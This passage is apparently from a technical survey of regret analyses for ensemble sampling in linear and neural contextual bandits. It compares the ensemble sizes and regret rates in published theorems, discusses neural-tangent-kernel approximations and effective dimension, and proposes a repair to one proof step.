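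Larger noise allows a smaller ensemble, and Janz and colleagues recommend increasing the noise rather than adding members because it takes no extra computation. Under Lee and Oh's condition, doubling the noise to $2\beta_T$ raises the passing probability from 0.159 to 0.31 and cuts the required ensemble from 147,000 members to about 39,000. In the click example, the leading term of the regret bound grows by only about 2%, because the higher probability of optimism almost cancels the effect of the larger noise.

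### Why the ensemble must grow with the dimension

An ensemble of at most $d/2$ members has linear regret on some problems. Janz and colleagues prove this with an example in which the set of arms is the whole unit ball. At the start, each member's estimate is a multiple of its initial random vector, and the best arm under an estimate points in the same direction as the estimate. The algorithm therefore plays an arm in the span of the $m$ initial vectors. The data from that arm change the estimates only within the span, so every later arm lies in it too.

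If the span has at most $d/2$ dimensions, there is a $\theta^*$ of length 1 that, with probability at least one half, has at most half of its squared length inside the span. When it does, no arm in the span earns more than $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ per round, while the best arm earns 1. The algorithm then loses at least a quarter of the best reward in every round, however much noise it adds to the rewards.

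This rules out ensembles much smaller than the number of features, at least for such arm sets. Ensemble sampling therefore has no computational advantage in linear models, because updating one Thompson sampling model takes on the order of $d^2$ operations per round, and an ensemble of at least $d/2$ members needs more than that. Janz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this and treat the linear case as a test of whether the method is sound.

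### Removing the factor of log T

Between the lower limit of order $d$ and the sufficient size of order $d\log T$ there remains a factor of $\log T$. Hwang and Oh trace it to the fine net, and the occasional redraws in their algorithm avoid it. If a redraw comes whenever $V$ has doubled in some direction, $V$ changes little in between, and the spacing of the net no longer depends on $T$. The proof has to cover each period between redraws separately, but there are at most about $d\log T$ periods, which adds only a logarithm of that number. The sufficient ensemble size falls to order

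$$d\log d+d\log\log T+\log\frac1\delta,$$

with the same regret rate of $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

Redraws only modestly reduce the ensemble size that the proof requires at ordinary horizons. For 20 features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, the detailed condition in their proof requires about 7,500 members, compared with 9,200 without redraws. After a trillion rounds, the figures would be about 7,600 and 17,000. Hwang and Oh drop the constants from both formulas in their simulation, which has 30 features and 10,000 rounds. The resulting ensembles, with 178 members with redraws and 553 without, have similar regret.

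Redrawing has two other benefits. The first is a better regret bound when there are few arms. With fresh noise, a factor of $\sqrt d$ in the bound improves to $\sqrt{\log K}$ when there are only $K$ arms. The proof fails with stored noise because the noise has helped to determine $V$, and $V$ determines how the noise affects each arm. Immediately after a redraw, the noise is independent of $V$, and it stays nearly independent if the next redraw comes soon enough. Hwang and Oh lower the threshold for redraws to a growth of as little as $1/\sqrt d$ and obtain regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log K}$, up to logarithms in $T$. The arm sets may differ from round to round but must not depend on the algorithm's earlier choices.

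Redrawing the noise also helps when the horizon $T$ is unknown. All the required ensemble sizes depend on $T$, and an ordinary ensemble cannot easily add members later, because each new one would need noise for every past reward. At a redraw, all members get new noise anyway, so the algorithm can add members then without discarding data.

### What each route allows

The last column gives the ensemble size each published theorem requires for 50 arms, 20 features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, with $\lambda$ as small as the theorem permits.

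| Result | Arms | Noise | Ensemble size | Regret | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Oh | fixed, finite | Gaussian, or symmetric with light tails | $K\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 147,000 |
| Janz and colleagues, 2024 | fixed, possibly infinite | uniform, with random sign | $d\log T$ | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ | 74,000 |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | fixed, possibly infinite | Gaussian | $d\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 488,000 |
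| Hwang and Oh | may change every round | Gaussian, redrawn at times | $d\log d+d\log\log T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | constant not specified |

Covering all directions never gives a worse growth rate than counting pulls. If there are fewer arms than features, the arms span at most $K$ dimensions, so one can rewrite the problem with $K$ features. Covering all directions also suits contextual problems better, because once enough members have large noise in every direction, it doesn't matter if the best arm changes from one visitor to the next. Hwang and Oh's theorem explicitly includes this case.

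Counting pulls works with many kinds of noise, as long as the noise values are independent and identically distributed and each member has a reasonable chance of passing the test. The Brownian argument depends on Gaussian noise. Janz and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for coin flips, but they expect the proof to need different tools.

The counting argument also depends less on the geometry of linear models, so it is easier to extend to other models. Sun and colleagues study neural networks and generalised linear models, in which the mean reward is a known increasing function of $x^\top\theta^*$, such as a logistic curve for clicks. For generalised linear models, they need an ensemble size of only order $\min(K, d)\log T$, but their theorem also requires a warm-up phase of order $d^4(\log T)^3$ rounds. With 20 features, $d^4$ alone is 160,000. For neural networks, their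 theorem requires an ensemble size of order $K\log T$.

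## Extending the proof to neural networks

A neural network's prediction is not linear in its weights, so Gaussian noise added to the rewards doesn't shift the prediction by a Gaussian amount, and the calculations for linear models don't apply directly. The neural proofs therefore assume a very wide network, which behaves during training almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the untrained network. Most of the linear argument then applies, with an extra error term for the difference between the network and the linear model.

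### A wide network as a linear model

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how fast the prediction for arm $x$ changes with each weight, starting from the initial weights $\theta_0$. For weights $\theta$ close to $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

For $\theta$ near the initial weights $\theta_0$, the network's output is approximately $f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, which is linear in $\theta$. NPR and Neural-ES start from weights at which the network predicts 0 for every arm, so the first term is 0. The remaining term is a linear model with feature vector $\psi(x)=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)/\sqrt N$ and parameter vector $\sqrt N(\theta-\theta_0)$, where $N$ is the width of the hidden layers.

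The approximation is only good near $\theta_0$, so training must not move the weights far. The penalty in the loss function prevents this. At $\theta_0$ the penalty is zero and the network predicts 0, so the loss is half the sum of the squared targets. Gradient descent with small enough steps never raises the loss, so the penalty $\frac{\lambda N}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ can never exceed this starting value, and

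$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_s(r_s+z_s)^2}.$$

For 10,000 unperturbed rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=1$, the distance is at most $100/\sqrt N$. In a network with two hidden layers of a million units each, this bound is 0.1, while the vector of initial weights has length about 1,400. The predictions can still change by a useful amount because the length of the gradient grows like $\sqrt N$. Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, prove a bound of this form, $2\sqrt{t/(\lambda N)}$, for their algorithm NeuralUCB.

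The inner product $\psi(x)^\top\psi(x')$ measures how similar two arms are for the network. When it is large, training on one arm also changes the prediction for the other. In the limit of infinite width, this inner product is the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced the kernel and proved that in this limit it does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a fully trained and sufficiently wide network makes the same predictions as kernel regression, a method that uses only the similarities between inputs. The bandit proofs rely on the equivalent description in terms of weights, which *Neural Tangents* (2019) credits to Lee and colleagues.

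The true rewards also have to be linear in these features, which seems a lot to ask of an unknown function. But the proof only needs this for the $K$ arms. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a wide enough network, some weight vector $\theta^*$ satisfies

$$\mu(x)=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta^*-\theta_0)$$

exactly for every arm. This is a system of $K$ equations with far more than $K$ unknowns, and it has a solution whenever the arms' gradients are linearly independent. No smoothness assumption on $\mu$ is needed. Zhou and colleagues point out that $\theta^*$ is not a true parameter of the environment and exists only for the analysis.

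### The kernel matrix and the effective dimension

For $K$ arms, the kernel gives a $K\times K$ matrix $H$ of similarities. Jia and colleagues compute it layer by layer. They begin with $\Sigma^{(1)}_{ik}=\tilde H^{(1)}_{ik}=x_i^\top x_k$, the ordinary inner product of two feature vectors, and then apply

$$\Sigma^{(l+1)}_{ik}=2\,E[\phi(u)\phi(v)],\qquad \tilde H^{(l+1)}_{ik}=2\,\tilde H^{(l)}_{ik}\,E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]+\Sigma^{(l+1)}_{ik}.$$

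Here $\phi(u)=\max(u,0)$ is the network's activation function, and $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with variances $\Sigma^{(l)}_{ii}$ and $\Sigma^{(l)}_{kk}$ and covariance $\Sigma^{(l)}_{ik}$. The matrix $\Sigma^{(l)}$ holds the similarities between inputs after they have passed through the random weights of the earlier layers, and $\tilde H^{(l)}$ adds the effect of training those weights. For a network with $L$ layers of weights, $H=(\tilde H^{(L)}+\Sigma^{(L)})/2$.

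With one hidden layer and feature vectors of length 1, the formula gives a similarity of 1.5 between an arm and itself, 0.78 between arms at an angle of 60 degrees, and 0.32 between arms at right angles. The ordinary inner products are 1, 0.5 and 0. A reward from one arm therefore gives this network some information about an arm at right angles to it, whereas it would give a linear model none.

The proofs assume that all eigenvalues of $H$ are positive, which makes the gradients linearly independent. They also need a bound on the size of $\theta^*$. If $h$ is the vector of the $K$ mean rewards, then

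$$\sqrt N\,\lVert\theta^*-\theta_0\rVert\le\sqrt{2\,h^\top H^{-1}h}\le S.$$

$S$ plays the same role as the bound on the length of $\theta^*$ in the linear model. It becomes large when similar arms have different rewards. For example, if two arms with means 0.6 and 0.4 are at right angles, $S$ can be as small as 0.76 with the kernel above. If their similarity is 1.499, almost the same as each arm's similarity to itself, $S$ must be at least 6.4. So the theorem covers any bounded reward function, but its regret bound is worse for rewards that are hard to fit with the kernel.

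A linear regret bound applied directly to the gradient features would grow with the number of weights. Jia and colleagues' test network has about 7,500 of them, so such a bound would be useless. What matters is how many directions the $K$ arms' gradients occupy, and the effective dimension measures this:

$$\tilde d=\frac{\log\det(I+TH/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of $\log(1+T\mu_i/\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ of $H$. A direction adds about 1 to $\tilde d$ if its eigenvalue is near $K$ and little if its eigenvalue is tiny. With 50 arms, $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 rounds, a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 adds 0.18. After a million rounds it adds 0.39, because the algorithm then has enough data for that direction to matter.

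The effective dimension can be larger than the number of features. With 50 arms in random directions and 20 features, again over 10,000 rounds, $\tilde d$ is about 15 when the kernel is the ordinary inner product and about 34 when it is the kernel for one hidden layer. The second figure comes from expanding the kernel in powers of the inner product. It is larger because the network can fit curved functions, so most arms have a direction that they share only in part with the other arms. If the arms are fixed and the eigenvalues are all positive, $\tilde d$ approaches $K$ as $T$ grows, because every term in the sum eventually grows as fast as the denominator.

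### The approximation error

The difference between a trained network and its linear model enters the proofs as one number,

$$\varepsilon(N)=C_1\frac{T^{2/3}L^3\sqrt{\log N}}{\lambda^{2/3}N^{1/6}}+C_2(1-\eta N\lambda)^J\sqrt{\frac{TL}{\lambda}}+C_3\frac{T^{5/3}L^4\sqrt{\log N}}{\lambda^{5/3}N^{1/6}}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac T\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size of gradient descent, $J$ is the number of steps, and the constants $C_i$ are unspecified. The first term is the error of the Taylor expansion at the trained weights. The second comes from stopping gradient descent after $J$ steps. The third arises because gradient descent on the network ends at slightly different weights from those that minimise the linear model's loss.

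The first and third terms shrink very slowly as the width $N$ grows. Zhou and colleagues bound the error of the Taylor expansion by a multiple of $\tau^{4/3}\sqrt{N\log N}$ for weights within a distance $\tau$ of $\theta_0$. Since $\tau$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$, the powers of $N$ combine to $N^{-2/3}\cdot N^{1/2}=N^{-1/6}$. Halving the error therefore requires a network about 64 times as wide. The error can recur in every round, so the regret bound contains $4T\varepsilon(N)$, and the network must be wide enough to keep this term small.

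Making the second term small can also require many steps. Jia and colleagues give a number of steps per update that keeps the term's total over $T$ rounds at or below 1. For 10,000 rounds, $L=3$ and $\lambda=1$, that number is about 430,000 if the unspecified constants equal 1. Sun and colleagues state no condition on $J$ in their theorem, although their proof needs one. They used 100 steps in their experiments.

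The formula also has no term for the size of the artificial noise. It relies on the bound $2\sqrt{t/(\lambda N)}$ on how far the weights move, which is suited to targets about as large as ordinary rewards. If the noise's standard deviation $\sigma_R$ is well above 1, the argument from the loss function gives only a bound about $\sigma_R$ times larger. An even wider network would compensate, so the larger noise affects the width condition but not the growth of regret.

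Real networks may do better than the linear models that approximate them. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of NeuralUCB that uses the gradients at $\theta_0$ as fixed features, and it had higher regret than the version with a trained network. They suggest that the fixed features don't capture everything a network can learn, and they leave an analysis without the neural tangent kernel to future work.

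### The proof for an ensemble of networks

Sun and colleagues prove their bound for Neural-ES by splitting each member's prediction into three parts. Let

$$A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}\psi(x_s)\psi(x_s)^\top,\qquad w_t(x)=\sqrt{\psi(x)^\top A_t^{-1}\psi(x)}.$$

These are the matrix $V_t$ and the arm's uncertainty from the linear model, with gradients as features. Member $j$'s prediction is then

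$$f(x;\theta_t^j)=\underbrace{\psi(x)^\top A_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\psi(x_s)r_s}_{\text{ridge estimate}}+\underbrace{\psi(x)^\top A_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\psi(x_s)z_s^j}_{\text{artificial noise}}+\text{an error of at most }\varepsilon(N).$$

The ridge estimate is the same for all members, since it contains only the real rewards. Its error comes from the noise in those rewards and from the penalty. The inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applies to the gradient features just as it does to ordinary ones. With high probability, the estimate is within $\alpha_tw_t(x)$ of the true mean for all arms and rounds, where

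$$\alpha_t=\sigma\sqrt{\log\frac{\det A_t}{\det\lambda I}+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

This is the confidence radius for the neural model. For a wide enough network, the logarithm of the determinants is at most $\tilde d\log(1+TK/\lambda)+1$, so $\alpha_T$ is of order $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the logarithm is rather loose, because it is computed as if the algorithm had pulled every arm in all $T$ rounds. In the example with 50 random arms, the bound is about 450, but the logarithm is at most about 255 however the 10,000 pulls are divided among the arms.

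For the artificial noise, Sun and colleagues use the same inequality, since the algorithm draws each noise value after it has chosen the arm. For any one member and round, the noise part is at most $\beta_tw_t(x)$ for every arm with probability at least $1-t^{-2}$, where

$$\beta_t=\sigma_R\sqrt{\log\frac{\det A_t}{\det\lambda I}+4\log t}.$$

(In the linear model $\beta$ stood for the confidence radius. Here it bounds the effect of the perturbations.)

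Optimism requires a lower bound on the same noise. For a sequence of arms fixed in advance, the noise part of the linear model's prediction for the best arm $x^*$ is Gaussian, as in the linear proofs. This does not carry over to the trained network, which responds nonlinearly to the noise. The proof shows only that the network's prediction stays within $\varepsilon(N)$ of the linear model's, so it guarantees optimism only up to this error, $f(x^*;\theta_t^j)\ge\mu(x^*)-\varepsilon(N)$.

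The variance is slightly smaller than in the linear proofs, because Neural-ES has no initial perturbation $w$. It equals

$$\sigma_R^2\big(w_t(x^*)^2-\lambda\,\psi(x^*)^\top A_t^{-2}\psi(x^*)\big)\ge\sigma_R^2\,\frac{\rho}{\lambda+\rho}\,w_t(x^*)^2,$$

where $\rho$ measures how well the initial pull of each arm covers the directions of their gradients. Sun and colleagues set $\sigma_R=\alpha_T\sqrt{(\lambda+\rho)/\rho}$, which brings the standard deviation up to at least $\alpha_Tw_t(x^*)$. An upward shift of one standard deviation is then enough for optimism, as before.

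They give the probability of such a shift as at least

$$p'=\frac{1}{4e\sqrt\pi}\approx0.052.$$

This is the same loose constant as in Agrawal and Goyal's linear proof, about a third of the exact Gaussian probability of 0.159.

This choice has a large effect on the ensemble size. The next steps follow Lee and Oh: Hoeffding's inequality over the members, then a union bound over pull counts. The pull counts are still enough to describe a history, because the test for optimism uses the linear model's noise, whose weights depend only on how often the algorithm has pulled each arm. With high probability, at least a fraction $p'/4$ of the members pass the test in every round, provided that

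$$m\ge\frac{8}{p'^2}\Big(K\log T+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

For 50 arms, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1.4 million networks, while Sun and colleagues used ten. With the exact probability of 0.159 in place of $p'$, it would be 147,000, the same as in the linear case.

### Adding up the regret

The rest of the proof divides the arms into two groups, as Agrawal and Goyal did for linear Thompson sampling. An arm is under-sampled if the reward lost by playing it is less than $2\varepsilon(N)+(\alpha_t+\beta_t)w_t(x)$, and sufficiently sampled otherwise. The under-sampled arms correspond to the unsaturated arms in the linear proof.

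If a member's noise is within its bound, its prediction for any sufficiently sampled arm is at most $\mu(x^*)-\varepsilon(N)$. An optimistic member predicts at least this value for the best arm, so the algorithm plays an under-sampled arm with probability at least $p'/4$ in each round.

Let $\bar x$ be the under-sampled arm with the least uncertainty. As in the linear proof, it follows that

$$w_t(\bar x)\le\frac{4}{p'}\,E\big[w_t(x_t)\mid\mathcal H_{t-1}\big].$$

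The loss in a round is at most $4\varepsilon(N)+(\alpha_t+\beta_t)\big(2w_t(\bar x)+w_t(x_t)\big)$. Substituting the bound on $w_t(\bar x)$ turns the bracket into a factor of $1+8/p'\approx155$ times the expected uncertainty of the played arm. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality replaces expected uncertainties with actual ones, and the determinant argument bounds their sum. The main term of the regret bound is

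$$\Big(1+\frac{8}{p'}\Big)(\alpha_T+\beta_T)\sqrt{T\big(2\tilde d\log(1+TK/\lambda)+2\big)}.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, $\alpha_T$ and $\sigma_R$ are of order $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. The perturbation error $\beta_T$ is $\sigma_R$ times another factor of order $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, so $\beta_T$ is of order $\tilde d$ and the regret is of order $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$. This matches the rate for linear ensembles, with the effective dimension $\tilde d$ in place of the number of features.

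Like the linear bounds, this one is far too large to be informative at ordinary horizons. In the example with 50 random arms and one hidden layer, if the reward noise has $\sigma=0.5$ and $S=\lambda=\rho=1$, the main term exceeds 100 million after 10,000 rounds, although the regret can be at most 10,000.

### Fresh noise and the extra factor

Jia and colleagues proved a better regret bound, of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, for NPR, which trains one network per round on freshly perturbed rewards. They use the same linear model, confidence radius and division of the arms, and the improvement comes from their bound on the artificial noise.

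With fresh noise, the noise part of each arm's prediction is Gaussian given the history, with a standard deviation of at most $\sigma_Rw_t(x)$. Such a variable exceeds $b$ standard deviations in either direction with probability at most $e^{-b^2/2}$. For all $K$ arms together, the probability is at most $Ke^{-b^2/2}$, which equals $t^{-2}$ for

$$b=\sqrt{4\log t+2\log K}.$$

So $\beta_t$ is $\sigma_R$ times this number, which contains no dimension.

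This calculation does not work for stored noise, which need not be Gaussian given the arms played and may have a standard deviation larger than $\sigma_Rw_t(x)$. The available tool is the inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, called self-normalised because it measures the accumulated noise relative to the matrix $A_t$ that the same choices produced. It bounds the length of the whole noise vector, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then allows for the case where the vector points entirely in the direction of one arm. As in linear Thompson sampling, that length is larger than the noise's typical size in any one direction, here by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d}$.

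The table compares the two proofs. The numbers are for the example with 50 random arms, one hidden layer and 10,000 rounds.

| | NPR (fresh noise) | Neural-ES (stored noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the noise, in units of $\sigma_Rw_t(x)$ | $\sqrt{4\log t+2\log K}$ | $\sqrt{\log(\det A_t/\det\lambda I)+4\log t}$ |
| Its value in the last round | 6.7 | 22 |
| Guaranteed probability of optimism | $p'$ | $p'/4$ |
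| Factor from the probability of optimism | 40 | 155 |
| Growth of regret | $\tilde d\sqrt T$ | $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

The published factor for NPR is $44e\sqrt\pi\approx212$, larger than the one for Neural-ES. Jia and colleagues chose it to cover very early rounds, when $t^{-2}$ is a large fraction of the small probability $p'$. The argument starts only after each arm has been pulled once, so with 50 arms a factor of 40 is enough.

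Sun and colleagues attribute the extra $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ to the stored noise and leave open whether ensemble sampling can achieve $\tilde d\sqrt T$. The gap does not appear in linear models with infinitely many arms, where Janz and colleagues' bound for ensemble sampling matches the rate of Thompson sampling. Fresh noise has the advantage only when there are few enough arms that bounding each one separately improves the rate.

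The counting argument suggests that a larger ensemble could remove the factor. For fixed pull counts, a member's noise stays within $\sqrt{2\log(K/q)}$ standard deviations for all $K$ arms with probability at least $1-q$. Chernoff's bound and a union over pull counts then show that, with high probability, at most a fraction $2q$ of the members ever exceed this limit at the same time, if

$$m\ge\frac3q\Big(K\log T+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

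With $q=1/\sqrt T$, the rounds that use such a member add only about $2\sqrt T$ to the regret. In all other rounds the noise satisfies a bound without the factor $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, so the total regret is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$. In the example, this choice of $q$ requires about 139,000 members, far fewer than the 1.4 million that the published theorem already requires. The requirement is more demanding for long horizons, because $m$ now grows like $\sqrt T\log T$. For fewer than about 5.5 million rounds, this choice has no theoretical advantage over using $T$ members once each, which amounts to fresh noise in every round.

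### A step that needs repair

The regret argument for Neural-ES contains a step that is valid for fresh noise and does not follow for stored noise. It concerns the rounds in which the chosen member's noise exceeds the bound $\beta_tw_t(x)$. The proof adds up the expected regret of each round given the history, and it allows $t^{-2}$ for this failure. So it needs

$$P(\text{the noise bound fails in round }t\mid\mathcal H_{t-1})\le t^{-2}.$$

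Jia and colleagues prove this statement for NPR, where the noise is still random once the history is known. The corresponding lemma of Sun and colleagues gives the same number, but only as an average over all histories. The history in their analysis includes every perturbation drawn so far, so it determines which members break the bound. An event with an overall probability of $t^{-2}$ can still be certain under a few histories.

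In an ensemble of $m$ members, the conditional probability is the fraction of members that break the bound. With 1.4 million members, $t^{-2}$ is smaller than $1/m$ from round 1,174 on, so from then on the inequality can hold only if no member breaks the bound. The lemma does not guarantee this, since it applies to one member at a time.

A union bound over the members repairs the step. The self-normalised inequality already holds for all rounds at once, so there is no need for a union over rounds as well. Applying it to each member with failure probability $\delta/m$ gives

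$$\beta_t=\sigma_R\sqrt{\log\frac{\det A_t}{\det\lambda I}+2\log\frac m\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every member satisfies this bound at all times. On such histories, the conditional probability of failure is zero, and the $t^{-2}$ terms disappear from the regret bound. The linear approximation must also hold for every member, but all members share the same $\theta_0$, and the bound on the Taylor error covers all weights within a given distance of $\theta_0$.

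The repair barely changes the theorem. In the example, the new term $2\log(m/\delta)$ is 34.3, while the published term $4\log T$ is 36.8, so $\beta_T$ in the final bound falls slightly. A cruder union bound over all members and rounds would give 52.7 and raise $\beta_T$ by less than 2%. The ensemble size enters only through its logarithm, so the rate $\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ is unchanged. The theorem's failure probability rises from $4\delta$ to $5\delta$.

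One can also keep the published $\beta_t$. The conditional failure probability in round $t$ has mean at most $t^{-2}$, so the expected sum of these probabilities after the first 50 rounds is less than 0.02. By Markov's inequality, their sum is at most 0.4 with probability at least 95%, so the failures add less than one unit of reward to the bound.

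## The conditions the neural guarantee depends on

The regret bound for Neural-ES holds only if the arms stay the same, the initial pulls give the algorithm some data about every arm, and the network is extremely wide. The algorithm still runs when these conditions fail, but the proof no longer applies.

### Fixed arms

The theorem of Sun and colleagues, like the counting argument for linear models, assumes the same finite set of $K$ arms in all $T$ rounds. If the feature vectors change every round, three parts of the proof fail.

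As in the linear case, the counting argument fails because no pull ever repeats, so the proof has to cover $K^T$ cases. For 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, the published argument would require about 116 million networks.

The initial pulls fail because the algorithm can't pull an arm that does not exist yet.

The effective dimension can also grow almost in proportion to $T$. Zhou and colleagues define it on all $TK$ feature vectors the algorithm will see, which makes $H$ a $TK\times TK$ matrix. If the same $K$ arms recur, only $K$ of its eigenvalues are positive, and the definition agrees with the one for fixed arms. If all the vectors differ, every eigenvalue can be positive. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, show that if every eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0$, then

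$$\tilde d\ge\frac{TK\log(1+\lambda_0/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

For 50 arms, 10,000 rounds and $\lambda_0=\lambda=1$, this is about 26,000. The regret bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS are of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, so they become useless once $\tilde d$ exceeds $\sqrt T=100$.

This result concerns the regret bounds, and the algorithms' actual regret may be much lower. The proof of one of the theorems is also faulty, because it uses a vector of mean rewards at 45 degrees to every eigenvector of $H$, which is impossible in more than two dimensions. The inequality above doesn't need that step, but it does need $\lambda_0$ to stay constant as more vectors arrive. With a fixed number of features, the vectors become crowded and the smallest eigenvalue shrinks. Deb and colleagues note that $\tilde d$ may grow only logarithmically if the eigenvalues fall fast enough. But as $\lambda_0$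 shrinks, the network width needed to represent the rewards grows like $1/\lambda_0^4$.

Other algorithms can handle changing contexts. Deb and colleagues train a single network and choose arms at random, giving lower probabilities to arms whose predictions are further from the best. If the network's cumulative squared error exceeds that of the best fixed weights by $R$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KTR}$. In earlier analyses, $R$ grew like $\sqrt T$. Deb and colleagues reduce this to $\log T$ by adding a small random perturbation to the network's output, which gives the loss a unique minimum. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithms, whatever the effective dimension. Their theorem has the opposite restriction on contexts. It assumes that the kernel matrix of the played arms' vectors is positive definite, so no vector may occur twice, which rules out a fixed set of arms.

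### The effective dimension approaches the number of arms

With fixed arms, the effective dimension approaches $K$ as $T$ grows, but only slowly. If $H$ has positive eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, then for large $T$

$$\tilde d=\frac{\sum_{i}\log(1+T\mu_i/\lambda)}{\log(1+TK/\lambda)}\approx K-\frac{\sum_{i}\log(K/\mu_i)}{\log(TK/\lambda)}.$$

The last numerator does not depend on $T$, so the gap between $\tilde d$ and $K$ shrinks only like $1/\log T$.

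Sun and colleagues give the upper limit as the larger of $K$ and the largest eigenvalue of $H$. In practice $K$ alone is enough. The logarithm is concave, so the sum is largest when all eigenvalues equal their average, which is 1.5 for one hidden layer and 2 for two. If this average is at most $K$, then $\tilde d$ is also at most $K$.

A limit of $K$ is not very reassuring, since it means that in the long run the bound treats the arms almost as if they had nothing in common. Take $H=I$, where a reward from one arm says nothing about the others. With $\lambda=1$, 50 arms and 10,000 rounds, $\tilde d$ is about 35. (It is still only about 44 after a trillion rounds.) Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for Neural-ES is

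$$\tilde d^{3/2}\sqrt T\approx20{,}800,$$

which is more than the 10,000 units of reward that an algorithm could possibly lose. Standard algorithms that ignore the features and estimate each arm separately have regret of order $\sqrt{KT}\approx707$. As $T$ grows, the ratio between the two rates tends to $K$.

The example with 50 random arms, 20 features and one hidden layer had an effective dimension of about 34, so its bound is almost as bad as when $H=I$, where the features are useless. With 50 arms, the rate of Neural-ES beats $\sqrt{KT}$ only if $\tilde d$ is below $50^{1/3}\approx3.7$. For NPR, whose rate is $\tilde d\sqrt T$, $\tilde d$ must be below about 7.1. The guarantee is therefore informative only if a few directions account for nearly all the differences between the arms' gradients.

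### Coverage

Neural-ES enlarges its noise by a factor of $\sqrt{(\lambda+\rho)/\rho}$ because it adds noise only to rewards and none to the regulariser, the penalty that keeps the weights near $\theta_0$. The missing noise removes $\lambda I$ from the middle matrix in the variance formula, which in the linear proof cancelled one of the inverses. For arms fixed in advance, the variance of the best arm's noise is therefore

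$$\sigma_R^2\,\psi^\top A_t^{-1}(A_t-\lambda I)A_t^{-1}\psi=\sigma_R^2\big(w^2-\lambda\,\psi^\top A_t^{-2}\psi\big),$$

where $\psi$ is the arm's scaled gradient and $w$ its uncertainty.

The coverage assumption limits how much variance is lost. Under this assumption, after one pull of each arm, the sum of the matrices $\psi(x)\psi(x)^\top$ is at least $\rho$ in every direction that the arms' gradients span. In these directions $A_t$ is then at least $\lambda+\rho$, so $\psi^\top A_t^{-2}\psi\le w^2/(\lambda+\rho)$ and the variance is at least $\sigma_R^2w^2\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$. The larger noise compensates for the factor $\rho/(\lambda+\rho)$.

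The earlier example with one feature shows where the factor comes from. After $n$ pulls of an arm with feature 1, the perturbed rewards give the estimate a standard deviation of $\sigma_R\sqrt n/(\lambda+n)$, while the arm's uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$. If $\sigma_R$ equals the confidence radius, the noise must rise by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda+n}{n}}$$

standard deviations to offset the largest possible underestimate. With $\lambda=1$, this falls from 1.41 after one pull to 1.005 after a hundred. With $\lambda=20$ and one pull it is 4.6, which has a probability of about 2 in a million.

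The problem can persist even when the algorithm has plenty of data about a similar arm. Suppose two arms are 10 degrees apart, and the better one has been pulled once and the other very many times. For a wide network with one hidden layer, their similarity is 1.45, compared with 1.5 between an arm and itself. The many pulls determine nearly everything the arms share, so the remaining uncertainty about the better arm comes from the part of its gradient that the other lacks, which has a squared length of about 0.098. With $\lambda=1$, the noise must now rise by $\sqrt{1.098/0.098}\approx3.4$ standard deviations, and the chance of this is about 4 in 10,000. The published factor covers this case because $\rho$ is about 0.05, which makes the noise 4.6 times as large.

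Coverage also conflicts with a small effective dimension. For a very wide network, $\rho$ is essentially the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, but a low $\tilde d$ requires most of the eigenvalues to be tiny. Suppose one of 50 eigenvalues is 75 and the others are 0.0001. After 10,000 rounds with $\lambda=1$, $\tilde d$ is about 3.6, just low enough for the rate to be better than $\sqrt{KT}$. But the noise must be 100 times larger, which makes the regret bound nearly 100 times larger. The theorem's conditions rule out avoiding this with a smaller $\lambda$.

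In linear models, the initial perturbation of Lee and Oh removes the problem. The penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ has the same effect as adding $d$ observations with reward 0, each with a feature vector of length $\sqrt\lambda$ along a different coordinate axis. The initial perturbation adds noise to these zero rewards, so every term in $V$ has its own noise.

Carrying this over directly to a network can break the linear approximation, which works only within a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ from $\theta_0$. The direct version penalises distance from a random point near $\theta_0$, with independent noise in every weight. To match the linear case, each weight's noise needs a standard deviation of $\sigma_R/\sqrt{\lambda N}$. A network with several hidden layers has on the order of $N^2$ weights, so the random point would lie at a distance of order $\sigma_R\sqrt{N/\lambda}$ from $\theta_0$.

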